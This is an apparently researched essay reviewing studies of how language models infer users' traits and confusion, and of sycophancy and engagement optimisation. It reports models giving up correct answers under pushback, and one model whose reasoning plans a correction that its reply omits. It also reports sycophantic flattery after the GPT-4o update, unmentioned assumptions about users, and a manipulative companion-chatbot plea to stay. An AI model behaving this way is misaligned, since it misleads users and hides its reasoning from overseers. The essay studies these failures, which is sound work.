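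Vaguer comments helped too, though less. A comment that explained the correction raised the success rate by about 9 points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. A comment that only pointed out the problem raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and one that said little more than "wrong" raised it by 3 and 10.

The researchers also showed a judge model pairs of revisions without telling it what the user had said. In the real cases where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour better style over corrected content. The low kappa casts doubt here too on which answers were really fixed, but the judge also did badly with planted errors, preferring the larger model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time.

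A user's words therefore carry information that a model often can't get by rereading its own answer. The study probably understates how much, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out comments that concerned only one person's needs. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan, the model couldn't have learned this by checking the recipe. Similarly, a model often can't tell from its answer alone what a particular person has failed to understand.

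### Asking questions to check understanding

An assistant can try to get more of this information by asking. Fichtel and colleagues had 277 people spend up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1, an open language model. They instructed the model simply to explain the topic to some participants, and to monitor the others' understanding and adjust its explanations accordingly.

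The model with the longer instructions asked more questions, gave shorter answers and got people to write more. Participants rated it higher for adapting to them and involving them, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7. But they understood the topic no better on average, answering 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly compared with 75.1% in the other group. The small difference on questions about applying the knowledge (69.5% versus 67.0%) was not significant.

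One reason may be that the model adjusted poorly when people did reveal a problem. An automatic analysis found that people said they didn't understand in only 14 of the conversations with the longer instructions. After they said so, the model's explanations became about 14% to 15% simpler for black holes and sleep but 38% more complex for Quarto, based on sentence and word length. These averages are very uncertain because there were so few conversations. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) describes a benchmark by Liu, Li and colleagues in which language-model tutors showed a similar weakness, often responding to a student's confusion with vague comments or a change of subject.

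People who explained more of the topic back to the model tended to score slightly higher on the comprehension questions. Explaining an idea may help people learn it, but those who already understood the topic would also have found it easier to explain. Either way, the assistant can check an explanation such as "4/52 times 3/51, because one ace is gone".

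## Do language models already form a picture of their user?

A language model can learn about its user by asking questions, which the user chooses how to answer, but it can also draw conclusions that nobody asked for. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro. If the user mentions the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the model answers as though the user were Japanese.

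Behaviour like this supports an argument for explicit user modelling. If a model infers things about its users anyway, the developer's choice is between a hidden user model and a visible one. But the argument applies to confusion only if models infer confusion as well as nationality, and if the inference affects their answers.

### Probes and steering

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer of its network. In Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, the list has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property, such as the user's level of education, from these numbers. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

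p = σ(w · h), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, and a probe for "went to university" has weights of 0.8 and 0.3. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, which gives a probability of about 79%.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests this by changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction v, which can be the probe's own weights:

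new h = h + N × v

With N = 2, the two activations become 3.6 and −0.4, and the probe's estimate rises to about 94%. If the model then writes as if the user were a graduate, the direction has some influence on its answers.

### A dashboard for the user

The idea of showing people a chatbot's picture of them comes largely from a group at Harvard. Two of its members proposed it in 2023. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a working version and tested it with users in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024).

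The researchers couldn't find a suitable collection of real conversations labelled with each user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations involving users with given attributes. To read an attribute, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the last message and trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence. For steering, they trained separate probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message. They then had Llama 2 answer 30 questions per attribute, steering it in opposite directions to get two answers to each question. GPT-4 judged which answer was meant for which kind of user.

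| Attribute | Accuracy of the best reading probe | Pairs of steered answers GPT-4 matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

Guessing would match half of the pairs. Some changes were hard to predict. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after its picture of the user was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

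The dashboard appeared beside the chat and showed each inference with a confidence percentage. Users could fix an attribute at 0% or 100% and get a new answer. Nineteen people used the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A program that labelled everyone a university-educated woman aged 18 to 64 would have done better, averaging at least 82%, because all the participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women.

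Participants rated their desire to see the user model 6.1 out of 7 on average. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy, some because of targeted advertising. One participant said of the user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

The controls also exposed unequal treatment. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day itinerary. Three people got more detailed answers with their gender set to male, and a woman who got better answers that way said she was sad that the settings didn't match who she was. The chatbot also suggested dresses to the man with the Maldives itinerary, because it was treating him as a woman. In cases like his, the dashboard correctly showed how the chatbot was treating the user, even though it was wrong about who the user was. Most participants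 were students or researchers, so other people might react differently.

### Reading the user or reading the words

Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, raised a doubt about the probe in a talk. If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy. It may be detecting the model's picture of a rich person, or only the association between the word "Rolls-Royce" and money.

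Chen and colleagues point out that the probes became more accurate in later layers, which suggests that they weren't simply reading the raw text. But each probe reads the activations at the last word, which contain information about the rest of the conversation only after the model's layers have moved it there. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the model were only collecting word associations.

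Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the doubt directly with a classifier that had no access to the model and only counted short sequences in the text of the same conversations. It predicted the four attributes with an accuracy of 92% to 98%. The reading probes' 94% to 98% lay within its margin of error for every attribute. Garg calls the score from the wording alone the floor, and measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe recovers:

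share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the ceiling is 100% and a probe scores 97%. If the floor is 49%, the probe recovers 94% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Garg found roughly this for probes that detect whether a statement is true, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations. If the floor is 96%, the same probe recovers only 25% of the gap, and a small error in the floor could account for that entire 25%.

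The wording was so informative because the conversations were written with instructions to show the attribute. Garg concludes that the 2024 probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

The steering experiments partly answer this objection. Changing the activations changed the answers, so the directions are more than a pattern that an outside program can find in the text. But it remains unclear what they represent. A direction learned from the conversations of wealthy characters might represent "this user is rich" or luxury in general, and either would change the travel advice. A stricter test would steer the model towards a rich user when the user is planning a holiday with a friend. If the suggestions for the friend became as expensive as those for the user, the direction would probably represent luxury in general.

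### What the model assumes

Choi and colleagues compare their readings with the model's behaviour as well as with the user's actual attributes. They continue a conversation with a question, such as where to renew a driving licence, whose answer depends on the attribute. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan, and they call this assumption a revealed belief.

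The researchers trained a decoder to read such assumptions from the activations. The decoder is a second language model that takes in the first one's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Its training data came from synthetic prompts covering dozens of attributes, from gender to how often the user exercises. The researchers then tested it on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose users had filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. The decoder was therefore better at predicting how Llama would treat users than at predicting their actual gender, as expected if it reads the model's own assumptions.

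This result covers only a small part of what a model might assume. The researchers found just two requests that revealed an assumption about gender without strongly biasing it: a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and an obituary. They found no suitable requests for other attributes, or for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. A model's assumptions about its user may therefore vary with what it is writing, rather than form a single picture.

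The researchers also strengthened groups of 8 to 26 neurons that they had linked to France, India or South Korea. Llama became more likely to name the linked country as the user's, and the decoder's readings changed accordingly, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the decoder reads something the model uses.

The report's summary also gives a more worrying example, in which a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. This is only an illustration, because the experiments tested traits such as gender, country, religion and occupation rather than paranoia. But it shows why the response matters as much as the inference, since an assistant that recognised signs of paranoia could also use them to answer more carefully.

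### A user vector that can be rewritten

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for a compact part of the activations that researchers can both read and change. Their method has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, for example whether their income is low, middle or high. Its probabilities for the options become the target.
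2. A set of weights, A, compresses the 4,096 activations at the end of the conversation into a "user vector" of 128 numbers: v = A × h.
3. A second copy of the model gets the same questions but not the conversation. Another set of weights, B, adds the user vector to its activations: new h = h + B × v.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's probabilities are as close as possible to the target. The model itself stays the same.

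The vector is the second copy's only source of information about the conversation, so its 128 numbers must contain the details needed to answer. Nobody has to label the users, because the target is the model's own assessment of them, whether or not it is accurate.

Simple probes recovered that opinion from the user vector with 77% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 80% from the full activations. To change it, Holmov and colleagues took the average vector for one kind of user, such as those the model considered low-income, and subtracted it from the average for another. They added the difference to the activations and counted how often the model's answer about the user flipped. For comparison, they did the same with the uncompressed activations, which is the ordinary way of steering, and with random directions of the same size:

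| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector worked best in all three models, though its advantage was much smaller in Qwen3. It was also imprecise. In Llama, using it to change one attribute flipped the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average, more often than ordinary steering flipped the answers about its target attribute. If a dashboard used this method, a user who corrected their income might also change the model's estimate of their education.

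The random directions show that disturbing the model isn't enough to produce these results. But the researchers tested the vector on multiple-choice questions like those they had used to train it, so a high score is partly to be expected. They also give examples in which steering changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story, but don't count how often this happened.

Holmov and colleagues' results give some support to Garg's concern about artificial conversations. They trained probes on prompts with an added statement such as "I don't have much money". On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts in Llama but only 0.43 on the model's inferences from natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on those inferences scored 0.70, but they weren't compared with a classifier that uses only the words, so the wording may explain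 much of that score too.

The vectors also show each model's default picture of a user when it has little information. In each model, the average vector corresponded to a European man with a middle income, no political leaning and a neutral mood. The models assigned high confidence only to this default user's harmless intent. A user who says little may therefore get answers suited to the default user instead.

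### Inferences that go unmentioned

*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, suggests that a model's written reasoning may not reveal its assumptions about the user. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 people, some well known in AI, and set tasks unrelated to who was asking. With the well-known AI figures, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. The drop was 5 points for one Anthropic researcher. Across the tasks, the reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of it.

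These average effects are small, and the models had been told who the user was. The study shows that information about a user can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning, but it doesn't show that models work out that information from conversation. Newer GPT and Claude models mentioned the user less often than older ones, but their behaviour still shifted.

### Evidence on passing states

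Nearly all the work on user models concerns stable traits, such as age and nationality, whereas confusion can pass within a minute. Holmov and colleagues include one momentary attribute, the user's apparent emotional state, but confusion isn't among its six options: neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited.

Research on emotion in text comes closer. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to sort about 400,000 short texts, most of them based on Reddit comments, into six basic emotions and neutral. In the smallest model they tested, a probe was right 72% of the time, compared with 51% when they asked the model to name the emotion. In a model 13 times larger, the figures were 81% and 79%, so the probe did little better than asking. Another language model had supplied the labels and rewritten or invented many of the texts to express a given emotion.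 Garg's objection therefore applies here too, and the accuracies don't measure whether the writers felt the labeled emotions.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, controlled for wording more carefully. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations to get a direction for each emotion. They then measured how active these directions were just before Claude replied to a user. A message about an eviction notice activated "desperate", though it didn't contain the word. In another test, they changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller. The activations changed as the dose became dangerous, which emotional words in the message couldn't explain.

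However, Sofroniew and colleagues report that these directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and what comes next, and don't by themselves track any one person's state. So they may not match the user's feelings. Someone who has taken a dangerous dose, for example, may be calm. All 12 of the paper's emotional example messages, including one about a break-in, activated "loving", which probably reflects the sympathetic reply Claude was about to write more than anything the user felt. A model can still work out a person's state by looking back over the conversation, but a developer couldn't read it from a single direction.

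None of these studies tests whether a model represents its user's confusion, and we found no other study that does. A convincing test would check whether a probe predicts users' own reports of confusion better than a classifier given only the words. It would then steer the model and check whether its explanations changed. The user who types "ok, so I just multiply them?" would be a good case, because it is hard to tell from the words alone whether they are confused.

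### Hidden or visible

There is good evidence that language models already form a picture of some of their users' traits. They give different answers depending on the nationality, gender or income that a conversation suggests, and these differences matter to users whether they come from a picture of the person or from word associations. It is a reasonable guess that models also do this for confusion, since a model trained on millions of human conversations has probably learned something about how confused people write. But nobody has shown that models track a user's confusion or use that information well.

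Even where the premise holds, a developer has more than two options. Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could use readings of the user model to block personalisation based on things the user didn't mean to disclose. They also propose, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. A traveller would presumably accept prices in the local currency, but not a false statement that there are no direct flights.

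A model's activations are temporary, but a decoder turns them into a plain statement, such as "low income" or "frustrated", that a company can store, search and combine with other data. Holmov and colleagues warn that their method could be misused to profile users. A stored profile can also affect the assistant's honesty. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that a short user profile in memory did more than anything else tested to make models agree with people.

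A display that only the developer sees wouldn't give users the control that people in the dashboard study valued. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, find that most interfaces to a model's internals serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users. They offer a speculative proposal for tools that let users inspect the model's picture of them. If an assistant guesses that a user is confused, it can show that guess without any access to activations, by writing "I may have lost you where 52 became 51" and letting the user correct it.

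## Does tracking the user's reactions make an assistant more sycophantic?

An assistant that writes "I may have lost you where 52 became 51" keeps its answer and changes only the explanation, but it could also change the answer. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. A system that counts signs of confusion or displeasure as failures could easily become sycophantic, because agreeing with people is often the quickest way to make those signs disappear.

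Suppose the user who squared 4/52 has already told some friends that the chance of drawing two aces is 1 in 169, and has bet them a round of drinks on it. The assistant says that the chance is 1 in 221. The user replies, "no, there are 52 cards in a pack, that's basic". The assistant could now do any of these:

- ask the user to try the same method on the five-card pack with one ace, where it plainly fails
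- agree that the answer is 1 in 169
- simplify until the claim is false, by saying that one missing card makes no difference in a pack this size
- drop the correction and offer to work out the chance of drawing three aces

Only the five-card pack helps the user, but it may well get another annoyed reply, whereas the user will probably say thanks for any of the others.

Training could favour the wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the explanation with the five-card pack satisfies 60% of users who object like this, and agreement satisfies 95%. If each satisfied user earns the model 1 point in training, the explanation earns 0.60 points on average and agreement earns 0.95. A separate reward for accuracy can reverse this, but only if it is worth more than 0.35 points. At 0.5 points, the explanation earns 1.10 and agreement earns 0.95. If the developers then add a second measure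 of satisfaction with the same success rates, the explanation earns 1.70 and agreement earns 1.90, even though the reward for accuracy hasn't changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models partly by rating their responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data.

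Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally did well in tests on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive user data. That data couldn't have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers.

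The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the detailed one, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when people eventually discover that an answer was wrong, but the card player may never find out and would then stay satisfied for years.

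Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. That data also comes only from users who chose to press a button. A system that inferred annoyance or confusion from messages would have a rating for almost every answer, even when the user never meant to give one.

### Do people's ratings reward agreement?

Human feedback doesn't always favour agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from the choices of paid workers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and only 1.5 in Community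 Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is a clearer sign of sycophancy when they are wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is probably closer to the Chatbot Arena votes, since both come from people judging answers to their own questions.

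Developers also use language models to grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with grading instructions that either stressed or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to stress them produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it, so not every social value has this effect. But an instruction to reward supportive replies to frustrated users would be close to the ones that increased it.

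### Profiles and memory

The earlier finding that stored profiles make models more agreeable comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault at all. The models answered with no information about a user, with a student's conversation history, or with a short profile distilled from that history:

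| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with conversation history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

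The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the profile's effect. Agreement didn't depend on how accurately a model had judged the student's personality. Even unrelated conversations, which contained nothing about the student, raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini.

An accurate picture of the user did matter when the models explained political topics. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Conversation history affected the ratings only if the model had inferred those views. When its inference was very accurate, the explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it made none.

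The newer study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, much less than the largest increases Jain and colleagues found. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, whereas long analytical texts slightly lowered it. Personal material before a question therefore seems to increase inappropriate agreement, even when it concerns someone else.

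Memory systems can also lose corrections. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems with five families of models, using artificial conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Sycophancy rates were up to 40% higher than when the models were given the original conversations. The main reason seems to be that the systems stored snippets of what users had said without the context that corrected it. For the card player, a system might store "thinks the chance of two aces is 1 in 169" without the explanation of why it is 1 in 221. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a stored claim of expertise leads a model to repeat the user's mistaken opinions.

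### Users who keep objecting

Current models often abandon a correct answer if the user objects for long enough. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is confidently wrong, never gives in and makes a new argument in every message. The conversations lasted up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a factual mistake, and half assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's false claim as its own view:

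| Model | Factual mistake, within 5 turns | Factual mistake, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for factual questions include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position even in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with its judgments on 88% of a sample. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are a better guide to everyday use.

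The models weakened their position in 44.3% of turns where the simulated user appealed to emotion, more often than when it used other tactics. The simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a display of distress can sway a model more than an argument can.

The correct position often remains in the model's reasoning during these failures, so ignorance doesn't explain most of them. Tang and colleagues found it in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed where they could read the reasoning. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply left the correction out.

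### Training a model to be warm

A developer whose assistant detects frustration will probably want it to respond kindly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for warmth has drawbacks. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten responses, then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

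The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. When the user also expressed sadness, the difference grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.)

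To check whether training on any new style would damage the models, the researchers also trained three of them on cold, direct versions of the same responses. These cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

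Commercial developers use more elaborate training, and the models in this experiment are now old, so the numbers may not apply to current assistants. But accuracy fell most when users were sad, so an assistant that becomes warmer whenever it detects distress could become less reliable for the people who most need a correct answer.

### How agreement affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines both the advice models give and its effect on people. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, whose members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home,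 but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing replies that endorsed someone's behaviour in a conflict with replies that disapproved of it. Two used written scenarios. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to the disapproving one. The scenarios produced larger differences. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

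People also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and rated its answers higher. They rated their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher, too. A company that judged the two chatbots by users' reactions would have chosen the one that left people less willing to apologise. But the experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval.

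Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no advice, and their results are more reassuring. Each of 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give someone else, and said which way they were leaning before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without advice. The biased advice still contained useful information, and it made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer.

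When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this benefit shrank, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings, perhaps because they compared endorsement with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with an exaggerated form of it. People may like agreement only up to a point. They probably also accept a correction about an investment more easily than one about how they treated a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

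### Changing the explanation without changing the facts

A supporter of user modelling can reply that an assistant can't correct a belief it hasn't noticed. To choose the five-card pack, it has to work out that the card player thinks the pack stays the same after the first draw. An assistant that ignored the player's beliefs could only repeat that the answer is 1 in 221. On this view, an estimate of the user's state should affect the form of an answer, such as its length, order, examples and tone, but not what the assistant presents as true or how confidently.

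Omissions complicate this distinction. An assistant that responds to the card player's annoyance by moving on to three aces says nothing false, but it leaves the player with a wrong belief and a bad bet. The content of an answer therefore has to include the corrections the user needs.

A reply's style can vary separately from its content. In one of their scenario experiments, Cheng and colleagues wrote endorsing and disapproving replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. A warm reply can therefore disagree with someone without losing its effect. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no evidence that flattery makes critical information easier to accept.

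Separating the two in training is harder. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the style, and checked 50 rewritten messages to confirm that the content was preserved, yet the trained models still made more mistakes. This is possibly because people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so models learn from text in which warmth goes with avoiding disagreement. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, but they consider it an open question whether either would work.

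Two results show that personalisation need not increase sycophancy. GPT-5.1 became no more agreeable when it had a student's profile, although even without one it found no fault in 41% of the dilemmas. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy with three simple changes to a memory system, without making it worse at recalling facts. Neither result shows that a model can adapt to a user's confusion or annoyance while staying accurate. None of these studies gave a model an estimate of the user's confusion and checked whether its claims changed.

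A developer could test this by asking a model the same question three times, once with a note that the user seems confused, once with a note that the user seems annoyed, and once with no note. Jain and colleagues propose a similar check during conversations, in which a system compares its reply with the one it would give without information about the user. For the card player, the examples and tone could differ, but all three replies should answer 1 in 221 and explain why it isn't 1 in 169.

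## What happens when an assistant is optimised for engagement?

An assistant can tell the card player the truth and still keep them talking longer than the problem requires. Engagement optimisation means training or designing a system so that people use it more. It differs from training on approval because people often keep using things they don't like or don't benefit from.

### A clear case and a borderline one

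Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. Suppose someone says goodnight to a companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or partner, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This reply is clearly manipulative because it works only by making the user feel guilty and contains nothing that would help them decide whether to stay.

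A borderline case is an assistant that writes "Before you go, one more thing" when the card player says goodbye. If the next message explains that the chance of two aces is 1 in 221 and that the player is about to lose a bet, most people would be glad of the interruption. If the next message is trivia, the assistant has used the player's curiosity to prolong the conversation. Even the correction would be better sent as a single message, so that the player could read it and leave. A useful test is whether a message would still work if the user knew why the system had sent it. The correction would pass this test, but "Before you go, one more thing" probably wouldn't.

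*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists a category of manipulative design that steers users towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction". By the definition above, a long conversation that the user wants isn't manipulation, no matter how much the company earns from it.

Estimating a user's state makes manipulation easier because it helps with timing. A plea for company works best on someone who is lonely, a sales message on someone who is wavering, and a teasing hint on someone about to leave. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because a company loses little by sending one of these messages to someone who ignores it, whereas a tutor that interrupts the wrong student wastes that student's time. A detector too inaccurate to guide a tutor could therefore still raise average use across millions of people.

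An assistant hardly needs a detector to know that a user is about to leave, because users often say so. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched real conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. They found a farewell in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a well-being app. Farewells were more likely in longer conversations, passing 50% in some of the longest, so the people who use a chatbot most are also the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

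### How a measure drifts

A measure can stop tracking what it stood for without anyone intending it. This pattern is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and in a chat product it could happen like this:

1. A company wants to know whether its assistant helps people. Its logs don't show that, so it counts messages per conversation.
2. At first the count is informative, because people who find the assistant useful ask more questions and people who don't soon leave.
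3. The company tries new versions on some of its users and keeps whichever version gets the most messages.
4. A version can get more messages by being more useful or by leaving questions half answered. The count is the same either way.
5. Each round of changes starts from the last winner, so half-answers can accumulate. The count keeps rising after the assistant has stopped getting better.

Suppose a clear answer to the question about two aces ends the conversation in two messages, the question and the reply. A vague answer, such as "it depends on the first draw", leads to two more questions and two more replies, for six messages in total. If the current version answers clearly 90% of the time, its conversations average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 messages. A new version that answers clearly only half the time averages 4.0. The company sees engagement, measured in messages per conversation, rise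 by 67%, while the share of people who get a clear answer straight away falls from 90% to 50%.

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human raters chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models, trained on users' behaviour, predicted whether someone would give a reply a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. The team used these predictions to help select training examples.

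The team then tested each new version for a week on randomly chosen users. It measured breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is the amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

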